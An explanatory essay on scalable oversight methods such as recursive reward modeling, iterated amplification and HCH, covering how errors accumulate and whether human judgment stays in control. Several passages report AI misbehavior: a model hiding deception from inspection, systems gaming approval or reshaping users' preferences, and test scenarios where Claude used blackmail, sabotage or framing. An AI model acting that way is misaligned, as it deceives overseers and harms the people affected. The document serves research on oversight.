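Jan Leike gave an example in the comments on *New safety research agenda* (Vika, 2018), a forum post that announced the proposal. One agent proposes a plan, and another points out its largest weakness. A person then judges the plan by deciding whether this really is a weakness and how serious it is. Only the evaluation is split into parts, and the planning agent can use any method. In the novel-writing example, most educated people could do the assistants' jobs, which the assistants also learn through reward modeling. The user's judgment therefore enters when the assistants learn to write summaries and again when the user grades a novel with the help of those summaries.

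*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes recursive reward modeling as a form of amplification. The judge of each new model is a person with access to the previous model, as in $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$, but the new model is trained to get this judge's approval instead of imitating the judge. This changes what human judgment controls. Perfect imitation would produce the equivalent of a huge tree of people consulting each other, so every step of reasoning would be one that a person might take. With reward modeling, the tree also contains models trained to earn high scores, which can use ideas that no person would have had. Hubinger notes that this could make the models more capable but also makes it harder to predict what the whole tree would do.

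One of Leike and colleagues' two assumptions is that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough. They assume this partly because most people manage to learn what others want, and partly because machine learning copes well with other vague concepts, such as what makes a picture look like a cat. Machine learning's success with such concepts depended on plenty of labeled data. Here the labels are the user's verdicts, so there is little reason to accept the assumption where the verdicts are poor.

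Leike and colleagues also assume that evaluating a result is often easier than producing it. This clearly holds for some mathematical problems. For example, finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take extremely long, but checking a proposed trip is quick. They acknowledge that yes-or-no questions are an exception, since judging a bare "yes" may be as hard as answering the question. They argue that the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, but the user must then be able to tell a sound explanation from one that is merely convincing.

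The evaluation also has to cover everything that matters. If the user and the assistants check plot, grammar and characters but nobody checks whether the novel copies an existing one, the reward doesn't depend on originality, and the agent may plagiarize. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose a list of things to evaluate and another look for omissions. They also suggest judging the list by what happens later in the real world. This would add outside information, because readers can dislike a novel that every assistant praised.

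The user's share of the evaluation shrinks as $k$ grows. Leike and colleagues compare the scheme to a company where managers evaluate their own staff, and the user teaches the staff, teaches the managers how to evaluate, and instructs the chief executive. In this comparison, the user has more influence than their share of the work suggests, because the assistants also learned from the user's judgments. But those judgments were about earlier and simpler tasks, so what makes a good novel, as opposed to a good summary, still has to be learned from judgments of novels.

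### The inductive argument

The induction in Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping* starts from a weak agent that can oversee a slightly smarter one by thinking for a long time. For recursive reward modeling, the full argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The first agent, $A_1$, is aligned, meaning that it behaves as the user intends.
2. If $A_{k-1}$ is aligned, a user with its help evaluates $A_k$ well.
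3. The error that each round adds stays within a fixed bound.
4. Therefore every agent in the chain is aligned.

The first premise is the most secure, because the user can judge $A_1$ directly. Christiano's version of the argument, from the same comments, may not need it. He writes that the process can start from something aligned, or that the amplification step can be designed to work from any starting point, as it did in 2018, when X started out answering at random. His argument also requires that amplification preserves alignment, that distillation preserves it when the teacher is smart enough compared with the student, and that amplification produces teachers that are smart enough. He expected almost all of the difficulty to be in one of the two steps.

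The argument relies on human judgment in its second premise, which requires more than an aligned assistant. An aligned assistant can do its best and still miss a plot hole, so the user also has to know when to trust it and when to check the novel directly.

The conclusion doesn't follow directly from the second premise, because a good evaluation doesn't guarantee a good agent. Leike and colleagues call this the reward-result gap. Even with a correct reward, an agent may behave badly because it never tried the better options during training.

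The third premise is too weak as it stands. A small error in each round can still add up to a large one, depending on what happens to the errors already there. Let $e_k$ be the share of cases that agent $A_k$ gets wrong, and suppose that

$$e_k = c\,e_{k-1} + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the new error in each round and $c$ is the factor by which old errors shrink or grow when passed on. Take $\varepsilon$ to be 1%, and let $A_1$ also start with 1%. If $c$ is 0.5, the error never reaches 2%. If $c$ is 1, it is 10% by the tenth agent. If $c$ is 1.5, it is already about 75% by the ninth. The new error per round is the same in all three cases.

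Leike and colleagues leave open which case applies, but they suggest that training might dampen errors, for example by using several agents together or teaching agents to look for mistakes. Smaller steps should make each new agent easier to judge, but they also require more rounds to reach the same level of ability, so they don't settle which case applies.

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes a hope that amounts to $c$ being below 1. The first AI systems that people rely on would not have to be perfect, because they would improve their own alignment and wisdom. The paper calls this a "Basin of Good Deference". Redwood Research also wants these systems to remain open to correction by some group of people. That condition seems important, because a system with a slightly wrong idea of alignment could steadily improve itself toward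 the wrong thing, and people would need a standard from outside the system to detect this.

### Two variants that move the person

Hubinger describes a variant of amplification that adds inspections. In his notation, $\text{Amp}(M)$ is a person who answers questions with access to a model, $M$. The model learns to imitate $\text{Amp}(M)$, and from time to time the improved $M$ replaces the older version helping the person. Whenever this changes the target that $M$ imitates, $\text{Amp}(M)$ inspects $M$ for deceptive or catastrophic behavior, using tools that reveal what happens inside the model and inputs designed to provoke bad behavior.

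In this variant, called intermittent oversight, the person also inspects the model, which can provide evidence that the model's answers don't contain. Hubinger argues that the overseer is always at least as strong as any system that $M$ has learned to imitate. He adds that this might not be enough, because $M$ could become stronger than its targets by finding a more efficient way to do what they do, and even a weaker model might be able to hide deception from a stronger overseer. The inspections would have to be frequent enough to catch deception when it first appears, before the model starts to conceal it.

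The person still depends on an earlier model for help with the inspection, so both could miss a flaw that the earlier model shares with its successor. The inspection also targets dangerous behavior rather than ordinary mistakes, so a model could pass it and still give bad advice about transit systems.

Christiano commented on the forum post that "the human isn't really an essential part" of iterated amplification. He thought people were reasonably likely to start the method from a simple "core" of corrigible reasoning instead of from a person. Corrigible reasoning accepts correction, or even helps with it. He added that the resulting systems would presumably still interact extensively with people.

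This seems to conflict with the 2018 paper, which says that a human must be involved because there is no external objective. But the two can be reconciled if the core contains the objective. People would then supply their judgment when they designed or chose the core, and the chain would start from it. The 2018 experiments came close to this by using a fixed program that people had written in advance, which worked because they knew the correct rules. For transit systems or economic policy, people would provide the core once and later rounds could not reveal what it had left out, as with the source labels in gradual self-training.

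### Recent systems that use parts of the schemes

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used a training loop much like recursive reward modeling to teach a model to write mathematical proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), experts first scored proofs as 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor errors or 0 for fatal flaws. A verifier learned to describe a proof's flaws and predict its score. But it could give a bad proof the right score while inventing the flaws, so the experts also scored the verifier's analyses, and a "meta-verifier" learned to predict those scores. With this extra signal, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, as rated by the meta-verifier itself.

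The verifier then served as the reward model for a proof generator. As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, so the experts began using the verifier's analyses to help them score new proofs. This matched step $k$ of recursive reward modeling, in which an earlier model helps a person judge a later one.

Shao and colleagues then automated the experts' part. The verifier writes many analyses of each proof, and the meta-verifier votes on whether the reported flaws are real. If enough of the confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score, it becomes the label, and if no reported flaw survives, the proof gets a 1. Shao and colleagues discard unclear cases or send them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human annotation entirely. People had written the scoring rules and provided the early scores, and they still checked the quality of the automatic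 labels. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgment.

Experts also graded the finished model's best proofs for several competitions. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. The experts' grades are better evidence that the chain still matched expert judgment than the comparison with other companies' models on 91 in-house problems, because the DeepSeek verifier judged that comparison. Mathematics is a favorable case, though, because experts largely agree on what makes a proof correct and can check a finished one without trusting the system that wrote it.

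Google DeepMind has tested using human judgment where an AI is least confident. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people and an AI model to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were accurate. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of the human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Giving those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

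Hubinger had proposed something similar for amplification, with the model taking H's place more often when it is confident. In the Google DeepMind study, people judged only about 15% of the sentences. The arrangement depends on the model's confidence being low when it is likely to be wrong, which was only partly the case. According to the study's figures, the AI made about 236 mistakes, roughly 125 of them in sentences where its confidence was high enough that they were not passed to people.

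Jain and colleagues also gave the human raters help from the AI on the harder sentences. This is close to what recursive reward modeling proposes, although they measured the raters' verdicts and did not train another model on them. Showing raters the search results and quotations that the AI had found raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. Adding its explanation, verdict and confidence made them rely on the AI too much. As the raters gained practice, the search results and quotations stopped helping, and the leading forms of assistance made their judgments worse.

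## How far human judgment resembles a labeled source domain

The results on gradual self-training apply to amplification and recursive reward modeling only as far as human judgment behaves like a set of source labels. It differs from source labels in several ways. People can keep providing new judgments, but the tasks they judge get harder, the models in the chain produce many of the new cases, and a model may be training to win the judge's approval.

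### When people answer

In gradual self-training, people label only the source data. Researchers set the problem up this way because labels are expensive, but the owner of a junk-mail filter, for example, could label two hundred new messages every month. Iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling collect new human judgments in every round, which gives them an advantage over gradual self-training. The error bounds for gradual self-training assume no new labels, so they are too pessimistic for a process that keeps receiving good ones.

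How much this helps depends on how often the person answers. Between those answers, H′ or a reward model takes the person's place, and it can only apply what it learned from earlier judgments. For example, a reward model that was last trained on human feedback in January and is still scoring work in June has been functioning as a source classifier for five months.

### What changes between rounds

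Covariate shift is a change in how common each kind of input is, written $P(x)$. Concept shift is a change in which label is right for a given input, written $P(y \mid x)$. Gradual domain adaptation mostly deals with covariate shift. In the portraits Kumar and colleagues used, hairstyles changed between 1935 and 1973, but anyone who could label the early portraits could have labeled the late ones just as easily. They withheld the later labels to imitate a situation where nobody has paid for them.

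In amplification, the later tasks are harder for the person as well as the model. A resident can judge whether a bus stop is convenient, but not whether a network of four hundred stops is well designed. Labels for the later tasks are missing because nobody can supply them. The comparison with a labeled source domain therefore fails here, and the newer methods are worse off, unless H can split the large task into decisions about as easy as the early ones.

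Difficulty also has no obvious measure of distance. The theory of gradual self-training needs small steps, and with images it is at least clear what a small step is. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured how difficult questions are for language models, using the published results of thousands of models on six sets of test questions. They applied the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, which gives the chance that model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly as

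$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - \beta_i)}}.$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the model's ability and $\beta_i$ is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%.

The resulting difficulties were only weakly related to human measures such as school grade or question length. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty at 0.49 in one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 in another. A sequence of tasks that looks gradual to a person may therefore contain large jumps in difficulty for the model.

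### Where the new cases come from

The classifier had no influence on the later portraits. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied the opposite situation. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs caused by the system's own behavior. A program that predicts car crashes does not cause the shift when it trains on summer data and then encounters snowy roads, but it does cause one if it warns drivers and they brake. Such a shift can be what people want, as it is when the warnings prevent crashes.

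A system can also improve its score by causing distributional shift instead of getting better at its task. For example, a news recommender trained to predict clicks can make its readers more predictable. It may drive away readers with unusual tastes, which is covariate shift, or change what the remaining readers like, which is concept shift. Krueger and colleagues note that the same can happen whenever a system trains on human feedback, since it can score better by making people's preferences easier to satisfy.

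Whether a system learns to do this depends on the training procedure as well as the goal. In a test by Krueger and colleagues, an agent repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowered its reward by half a point immediately and raised it by one point in the next step. The agent was trained only on its immediate reward, so it should have learned to defect, and with the basic training method it did. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained many agents side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Agents that cooperated consistently had higher scores, so they were copied more, and cooperation often became the most common choice.

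They also simulated a news service in which showing an article raised readers' interest in its topic. With the outer loop, the recommender's accuracy rose faster, and readers' interests changed faster and further. The readership usually shrank to a single type after a few hundred steps. Moving each learner between copies of its environment, so that it couldn't benefit from changes it had caused, mostly solved the problem in the simple test but not in the news simulation.

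Krueger and colleagues built the readers' reactions into the simulation, so it isn't evidence about real readers. But it shows that a harmless-looking change in how developers train a system can lead the system to exploit such reactions. A company that trains several assistants and keeps the one users rate highest is running an outer loop of this kind.

Some of this shift is unavoidable in amplification and recursive reward modeling, because H reads subanswers that X wrote and the reward model scores work that the agent produced. How much the models influence the shift depends on the design. In 2018 the experimenters chose the distribution of questions in advance, so X controlled only the subanswers. For realistic tasks, Christiano and colleagues expect the designer to build a set of questions broad enough to cover every subquestion that comes up, and those subquestions depend partly on X's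 earlier answers.

The number-line example was tractable in part because the classifier's mistakes did not move the later points. Here, X's mistakes can change which questions H asks. If X persistently underestimates maintenance costs, for example, H will ask fewer questions about maintenance, and the chain will produce less of the data that could reveal the mistake.

### Pressure to win approval

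Labeling a portrait does not change the portrait, but training a model on human approval changes the model so that it gets more approval. This can make a judge's verdicts uninformative even if the judge is as good as before.

Given 100 drafts, half of them right, a reviewer who approves 90% of right work and 30% of wrong work will approve 45 right drafts and 15 wrong ones. If training then leaves only the kinds of drafts that the reviewer approves, in the same proportions, three quarters of the drafts will be right, up from half. But the reviewer, who used to catch 70% of the wrong drafts, will now catch none, because the only wrong ones left are of kinds that this reviewer misses. The reviewer will approve every draft, so the verdicts will no longer distinguish right drafts from wrong ones. Further training on them can even lower the share of right drafts if a convincing wrong draft is easier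 to produce than a right one.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute make this argument about AI systems that do safety research. They grant that human researchers also make mistakes and want their reviewers' approval. But they expect the problem to be worse in AI-written research because training selects more strongly for approval, which concentrates the remaining errors where reviewers are least likely to look. They add that AI systems may make kinds of mistakes that people don't make and that reviewers have no practice in finding.

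The amount of pressure depends on the design. In the 2018 version of amplification, X only imitates, and nothing rewards it for pleasing H, whereas recursive reward modeling rewards the agent for approval. This difference may not last, because Christiano and colleagues suspect that many important applications of amplification would also learn a reward function and train X to maximize it.

### What happens if people stop answering

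These differences matter more or less depending on how developers run the chain. The table compares gradual self-training with three possible designs.

| Design | When people judge | What changes | Source of new cases | Pressure to win approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual self-training | Before the chain starts | Look of the inputs | The world | None |
| Amplification, H′ frozen early | In the first rounds | Difficulty | Partly X | Little if X imitates |
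| Amplification, H′ updated every round | In every round | Difficulty | Partly X | Little if X imitates |
| Training only on tasks people can judge | During training, on those tasks | Difficulty or setting | Later use | Depends on the training method |

If developers train H′ on transcripts of two-step and four-step permutation questions and then stop asking H, this could work well, because the right way to combine two subanswers is the same for 4 steps as for 64. But in planning a transit system, the relevant considerations change with scale. Someone placing one bus stop has little reason to think about rents across a region. If H′ has trained only on such decisions, X's evaluation of a whole network will be based on judgments about individual bus stops.

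This is close to gradual self-training, where each classifier inherits the mistakes of the one before, but a frozen H′ cannot drift in how it combines answers. Its errors come from the subanswers and from cases unlike any it trained on.

Anthropic ran into the second kind of error with a reward model. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted examples of the company's model, Claude, behaving well while working independently with software tools. Choosing the examples with their existing reward model worked worse than having a language model screen out bad behavior. They believe the reward model was poorly calibrated for this setting. Until then, most of the company's harmlessness training had consisted of chats without tools.

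Updating H′ in every round fixes part of the problem. H can consider rents when the questions reach a regional scale, and can object when people's wishes change. But H still decides based on what X reports. It is as if the people who labeled the portraits got a few new ones every year, but had to label them from captions written by the previous classifier. Their labels would reflect current fashions but repeat any mistake in the captions.

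### Training only on tasks people can judge

Developers could also avoid hard judgments altogether by training a model on tasks that people can judge well and hoping that it applies the same skill to harder ones. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalization. This design most resembles training on a single set of source labels, but it has no intermediate steps.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured accuracy on hard questions after training on easy questions, after training on hard ones, and without either. They then calculated how much of the benefit of hard training data the easy data provided:

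$$\text{supervision gap recovered} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}.$$

If a model scores 50% without training, 60% after training on hard questions and 58% after training on easy ones, the easy data recovers 80% of the gain from the hard data. In most of Hase and colleagues' tests, the figure was between 70% and 100%. For example, they used science questions from grades three to five to prepare models for grade-eight questions, and high-school questions to prepare them for college ones. Easy data can be the better choice, because hard questions cost more to label and their labels contain more mistakes. Hase and colleagues cite evidence that physicists who have a PhD or are working toward one get up to 40% of some specialized problems wrong.

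Their explanation is that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has. If that is right, the examples mainly show what kind of answer people want, and the model's earlier training supplies most of the information about hard questions. This is more encouraging for college physics, which textbooks cover, than for a transit plan that nobody has designed yet.

Kordi and colleagues got less encouraging results with finer divisions. They sorted each set of questions into ten groups by difficulty, trained models on one group and tested them on the other nine. Training helped most on neighboring groups. As the gap in difficulty grew, the benefit shrank, and eventually the models did worse than with no extra training. On one broad set of academic questions, models trained on the easiest group did well on nearby groups, but their performance fell quickly from the middle of the scale onward.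 Training on the hardest questions also often failed to help with easy ones.

Kordi and colleagues conclude that earlier work, including that of Hase and colleagues, may have overestimated how well training transfers. But the two studies partly address different questions. Hase and colleagues mostly sorted questions by their difficulty for people, which determines where people can no longer label reliably. Difficulty for the model probably determines whether training transfers. A developer needs training to transfer to questions that people can't label reliably, and because the two measures of difficulty barely correlate, neither study alone can show that it does.

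The ability to judge solutions might transfer from easy problems to hard ones better than the ability to produce them. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on the three easiest levels of a set of competition mathematics problems and used them to score solutions at all five levels. A small model trained with such rewards solved 34.0% of the test problems, compared with 33.0% for the previous best method, which used answers from every level.

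Most of that improvement came from easy problems. With one set of training data, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the easy levels from 28.2% to 45.4%, but on the hard levels only from 12.2% to 14.9%. With a better set, accuracy on the hard levels rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, about three more problems out of roughly 260. Another run that used only easy problems for reinforcement learning reached the same 16.0%, so it isn't clear that scoring hard solutions added anything. One run that did score them lowered accuracy on the hard levels to 10.7%.

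The reward models did better when used to choose among finished solutions. In a programming test, a reward model trained only on introductory problems picked the best of 16 attempts. This raised the share of interview-level problems solved completely from 3.3% to 10.7%, and of competition problems from 0% to 3%. The contrast fits the argument about pressure, because choosing among 16 attempts puts much less pressure on the reward model's weaknesses than training against it for thousands of steps.

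Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2024) came closer to self-training in *EnsemW2S*. They trained several weak models on easy questions, each focusing on what the earlier ones got wrong. They then used the weak models together to label hard questions and trained a stronger model on these pseudo-labels. On hard questions from a different dataset, the method improved the weak models by up to 6% and the stronger one by up to 2.28%. The experiment included only one step from weak models to a stronger one, so it doesn't show what would happen over a long chain of such steps.

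Kutasov and colleagues got more impressive results, but they tested a change of setting rather than difficulty. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue its assigned goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime, and it misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training on about 10,000 examples of Claude resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained Claude's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and it fell to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

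The researchers got the same improvement from much less data by training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. Three million tokens (pieces of text, typically a few characters long) of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test. The model trained on the advice also did better in a broader automated assessment, whereas training directly on situations like the test did not reduce misbehavior in that assessment.

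Human judgment entered this process mainly through Anthropic's constitution, a document on how Claude should behave. Claude drafted the advice and then rewrote it to follow the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewriting, the rate of misbehavior was 19%. So people wrote this standard once, and it shaped behavior in situations that no person had labeled. Source labels achieve less than this in most of the experiments above. But people can easily tell that blackmail is wrong, and the study doesn't show that good behavior also transfers to work that people cannot assess. Kutasov and colleagues also say they cannot rule out harmful behavior outside their tests.

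All these studies used target tasks where researchers knew the right answers or could at least recognize misbehavior. Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers can't do this for the tasks where it matters most, because nobody can measure how well training transfers to a task they can't evaluate. Their example is a model trained to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will become good at designing new ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty reliably, the model may only learn to predict the results of bad tests. Developers would need either a theory that predicts when training transfers or a better way to evaluate the hard task.

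The theory of how learning generalizes from imperfect measures of a goal is in its early stages. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) extends the probably approximately correct (PAC) framework, which is used to work out how many examples a learner needs to reach low error with high probability. The extension concerns how many imperfect measures of a goal a learner has to see before it also does well on related, unseen measures. Its guarantees depend on assumptions about how the seen and unseen measures are connected. Gradual domain adaptation has the same weakness, since it assumes that the same features go with the same labels throughout.

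### What counts as an error

The comparison has so far assumed that a judgment is either right or wrong. That assumption is safe for source labels, because a label is a measurement of something that doesn't depend on the labeler. If someone wrote a 4 for a collection of handwritten digits, a label of 9 is wrong no matter who assigned it.

Some judgments serve as a standard instead. Until 2019, a metal cylinder kept near Paris defined the kilogram, so its mass could not differ from one kilogram. H's way of combining answers is partly such a standard, because it helps define the task. Christiano and colleagues write that if there were an outside measure of quality, nobody would need H's decomposition, and an AI could search for whatever best predicted that measure.

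H's judgments can reflect both mistakes and priorities. Suppose H compares two transit designs, counts the cost of construction twice and gives little weight to the outskirts. The double counting is a mistake, but the low weight is a priority that is H's to set, even if other people dislike it. Both appear in the transcripts as a preference for the cheaper design, and H′ learns them in the same way. Christiano and colleagues say that methods that try to infer people's real preferences from their behavior also have trouble here, because nobody ever observes the truth about those preferences. Amplification avoids the problem by defining the target as what H does, including H's mistakes.

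One remedy is to use a better version of H as the standard. Writing as paulfchristiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano described a person who can consult a machine that answers every question exactly as that person would with access to the same machine. The person in effect consults copies who consult further copies, and so on. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". If $H(Q, M)$ is the answer that H gives to question $Q$ with access to machine $M$, then HCH satisfies

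$$\text{HCH}(Q) = H(Q, \text{HCH}) \quad \text{for every } Q.$$

HCH is the ideal that amplification is meant to approximate. Let $M_0$ be H without help, and let $M_d(Q) = H(Q, M_{d-1})$. If each copy asks ten subquestions, $M_3$ consists of 1,111 copies of H. If X imitated its training answers perfectly and learned in separate rounds, it would give the same answers as $M_{k-1}$ after $k$ rounds.

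We can now judge X's answers against what H would say without help, what HCH would say, and the facts. Suppose a city asks X how many passengers a day a proposed line will carry in its fifth year, and which of two designs, A or B, is better for the city. X answers 45,000 and design B.

| Yardstick | Passengers per day | Better design |
|---|---|---|
| H without help | 60,000, so X is wrong | A, so X is wrong |
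| HCH | 45,000, so X is right | B, so X is right |
| External fact | 30,000, so X is wrong | No fact settles it |

Without help, H relies on a rough impression of demand. The copies of H in HCH look up current usage and the capacity of each route, so their estimate is much closer to actual demand. But they all share H's belief that new lines attract drivers out of their cars, which is false in this city. Consulting one another doesn't reveal this shared error, which shows up only in the passenger count five years after the line opens.

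On the second question, H initially prefers A because it is cheaper. When H learns from the copies that A would leave people in the outskirts with a commute of over an hour, H chooses B. H would take back the first answer, so it seems natural to call it a mistake, but another person might read the same findings and still prefer A, and no passenger count would prove that person wrong. The city could use a satisfaction survey as the external standard, but choosing the survey is itself a value judgment.

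The choice of standard also affects what it means for errors to accumulate. In the recurrence for accumulating error, the share of wrong answers is undefined until someone specifies what counts as a correct answer. For example, X could come closer to HCH in every round while its passenger forecasts stayed just as far from the truth.

### Objections to HCH as a yardstick

In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano calls HCH "our best precisely specified model" of a person's enlightened judgment, but also "pretty problematic". In a comment on the post, the reader cousin_it questioned the precision because the equation for HCH probably has many solutions, some of which may be strange. Suppose that H, when asked whether a bridge is safe, always passes the question on to the machine and repeats the reply. Then the equation is satisfied whether the machine answers yes or no. Limiting the depth of the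 tree solves this, because $M_0$ has to answer alone and its answers determine every level above it. But someone then has to choose the depth, and the definition gives no reason to prefer $M_5$ or $M_6$ if they disagree.

Inconsistent values raise a similar difficulty. If H's choice between A and B depends on whether the drawbacks or the benefits come first, the way the tree divides the question determines the answer. In a discussion of *Problems with amplification distillation*, a defender of the approach saw many possible concerns with relying on corrigibility, but did not see why inconsistent values should be one of them. A critic answered that they leave the problem ill-defined. The defender's position is reasonable if the aim is a corrigible system, one that people can correct. It doesn't help someone who wants to use HCH to decide whether an answer is right, because HCH would then have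 to give the same answer however the question is divided.

Other critics doubt that many short pieces of thinking add up to one long one. Supporters give the example of choosing where to buy a house, where separate copies can research hundreds of cities, with dozens of neighborhoods in each, and report back. This works for searching and comparing, but it is less convincing for work that depends on one person slowly coming to understand a subject, since each copy in the tree has only a short time. Supporters add that a person who thought alone for ten thousand years might not keep the same values, so one long stretch of thinking isn't obviously safer.

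A very large tree could also spread bad ideas. One copy far down could ignore its question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to hear some argument. If the argument is catchy enough, each copy passes it upward, whether or not it is true. With enough copies, the arguments that reach the top could be the catchiest of an enormous number. The usual reply is that a careful H would expect this and could devote more than 99% of the tree to having separate teams criticize each other's work. That would be very wasteful, but HCH doesn't need to be efficient.

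The reply works only against arguments that some copies of H find convincing and others don't. Every critic in the tree is H, so none would catch an argument that H always falls for. Bowkis and colleagues raise a related problem about research by AI systems that share the same training. Ten papers that all rely on one mistaken assumption provide much less evidence than ten independent ones, and it is hard to tell from the papers how much they have in common. In HCH, the copies differ only in their questions and the answers they have received.

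The most practical objection is that nobody can run HCH. The kilogram cylinder in Paris was hard to reach, but people could take it out and weigh things against it. For passenger numbers and repair costs, the facts are a better standard, although people may not know them until years later. For the choice between A and B, people can only compare X's answer with small parts of the tree, such as a single question, its subanswers and what H concludes from them.

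## Judging one part of a task without seeing the whole

A local judgment is a verdict on one step of a task, given only that step's inputs. Someone makes one when they check a single question, its subanswers and H's conclusion. A whole-task judgment is a verdict on the final result, made with access to all the relevant information. Amplification relies on local judgments because H sees only small parts of a large task. The hope is that if every step is sound, the result will be sound too.

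This works for permutations, where correct lookups and a correct rule always give a correct answer. In other tasks, the result can be wrong even if nobody misjudges a step. A judge may reason correctly from a false subanswer, or may never see the part of the task that would change the verdict. Some flaws lie in the combination of steps. For example, an attacker might get into a network through a login and a file transfer that each look ordinary in the log.

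### Summaries of summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarize whole novels. They describe their method as a version of iterated amplification with a fixed way of splitting the task. It is also a form of recursive reward modeling if the lower summaries are meant to help a person judge the higher ones.

The models were from the GPT-3 family and could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, while the training books averaged over 100,000 words. A program therefore cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarized each passage, then summarized groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and kept summarizing the results until one summary covered the whole book, which usually took four levels. Each input also included earlier summaries from the same level, so the model had some idea of what had already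 happened.

Labelers wrote example summaries for the model to imitate and compared pairs of the model's summaries to train a reward model. Above the lowest level, labelers judged each summary only against the model's input summaries, without considering the part of the book those summaries covered. Reading a whole book took a labeler over 12 hours on average and summarizing it took another hour, together more than fifty times as long as one of these smaller tasks.

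In one passage of Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for "their hand". The rest of the chapter makes it clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the passage alone doesn't, and the model's summary mistakenly turned it into a request for "her hand in marriage". A labeler who saw only the passage could reasonably accept that. If the summary one level up then reports a marriage proposal, it is faithful to its input, so under the rules a labeler should rate it as accurate. The same is true at every level above. The summary of the book could then include a proposal that never happened, even though every labeler had judged correctly.

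### What readers of the whole book found

To test the finished summaries, Wu and colleagues chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads. The models had not seen these books in training. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. They agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of the models' summaries were better.

Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and over 15% scored 5, but on average they were much worse than the human ones. The model's book summaries also scored well below its summaries at any single step. Wu and colleagues think this is because errors from every level end up in the final summary, much as X's errors compound on longer permutation questions. Part of the gap may instead be because a whole book is harder to summarize than a page.

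Labelers most often complained that the model confused characters and credited them with each other's actions. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. Wu and colleagues also point to themes that build up slowly, such as resentment that shows only in small details. Each detail may be too minor for a chapter summary, so a labeler would be right to accept its omission every time, and the theme would be missing from the summary of the book.

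Training on the higher levels might seem the obvious remedy, but it didn't help. Models trained on only the first group of passages and the summary that combined them did about as well as models trained on the full tree. The last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues suggest several possible reasons:

- They did little tuning of the largest models, because of the cost.
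- Labelers agreed less with each other when the summaries they were given were less coherent, so the training signal was noisier higher up.
- Only about a third of the training tasks were at the lowest level, where most of the work is. The best full-tree model had become worse at the lower levels while improving at the higher ones.

None of this adequately explains why the last model got worse at every level, and Wu and colleagues could not rule out a bug or chance. They noticed the decline from ratings of single steps before anyone rated that model's summaries of whole books. So these ratings still helped show which model was better, although they overestimated the quality of the final summaries.

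Wu and colleagues considered having labelers judge each summary against the book itself, using the lower summaries as an aid and returning to the text when necessary. They thought this might reduce the accumulation of errors, but decided against it because of the models' limited context, the extra engineering and the added work for labelers. The method would also have depended on labelers knowing when to check the text. A marriage proposal is plausible in an Austen novel, so a labeler might not have gone back and found the dance.

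Models can now process a whole novel at once, so nobody needs to summarize one this way. But people still read at the same speed, and anyone supervising work on a much larger body of material will see most of it through summaries.

### Judges who see one step of an argument

Christiano and colleagues had left open whether people can split up real tasks. The research organization Ought (2020) studied part of this question in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. The experiment came out of Ought's work on factored cognition, which breaks mental work into small pieces that are easier to check and automate.

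An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, for example, that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then argued for the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and another expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step, either a subclaim with its quotations or the main claim with its subclaims, and estimated how likely that claim was to be true. The procedure accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

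Ought analyzed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. It collected 2,722 judgments on three versions of each: the bare claim, the claim with quotations, and the full argument with subclaims. Judges who saw only the bare claim did no better than chance. With the full argument and the best rule for combining judgments, the procedure accepted 10 of the true claims and 1 of the false ones, so acceptance raised the odds that a claim was true about tenfold.

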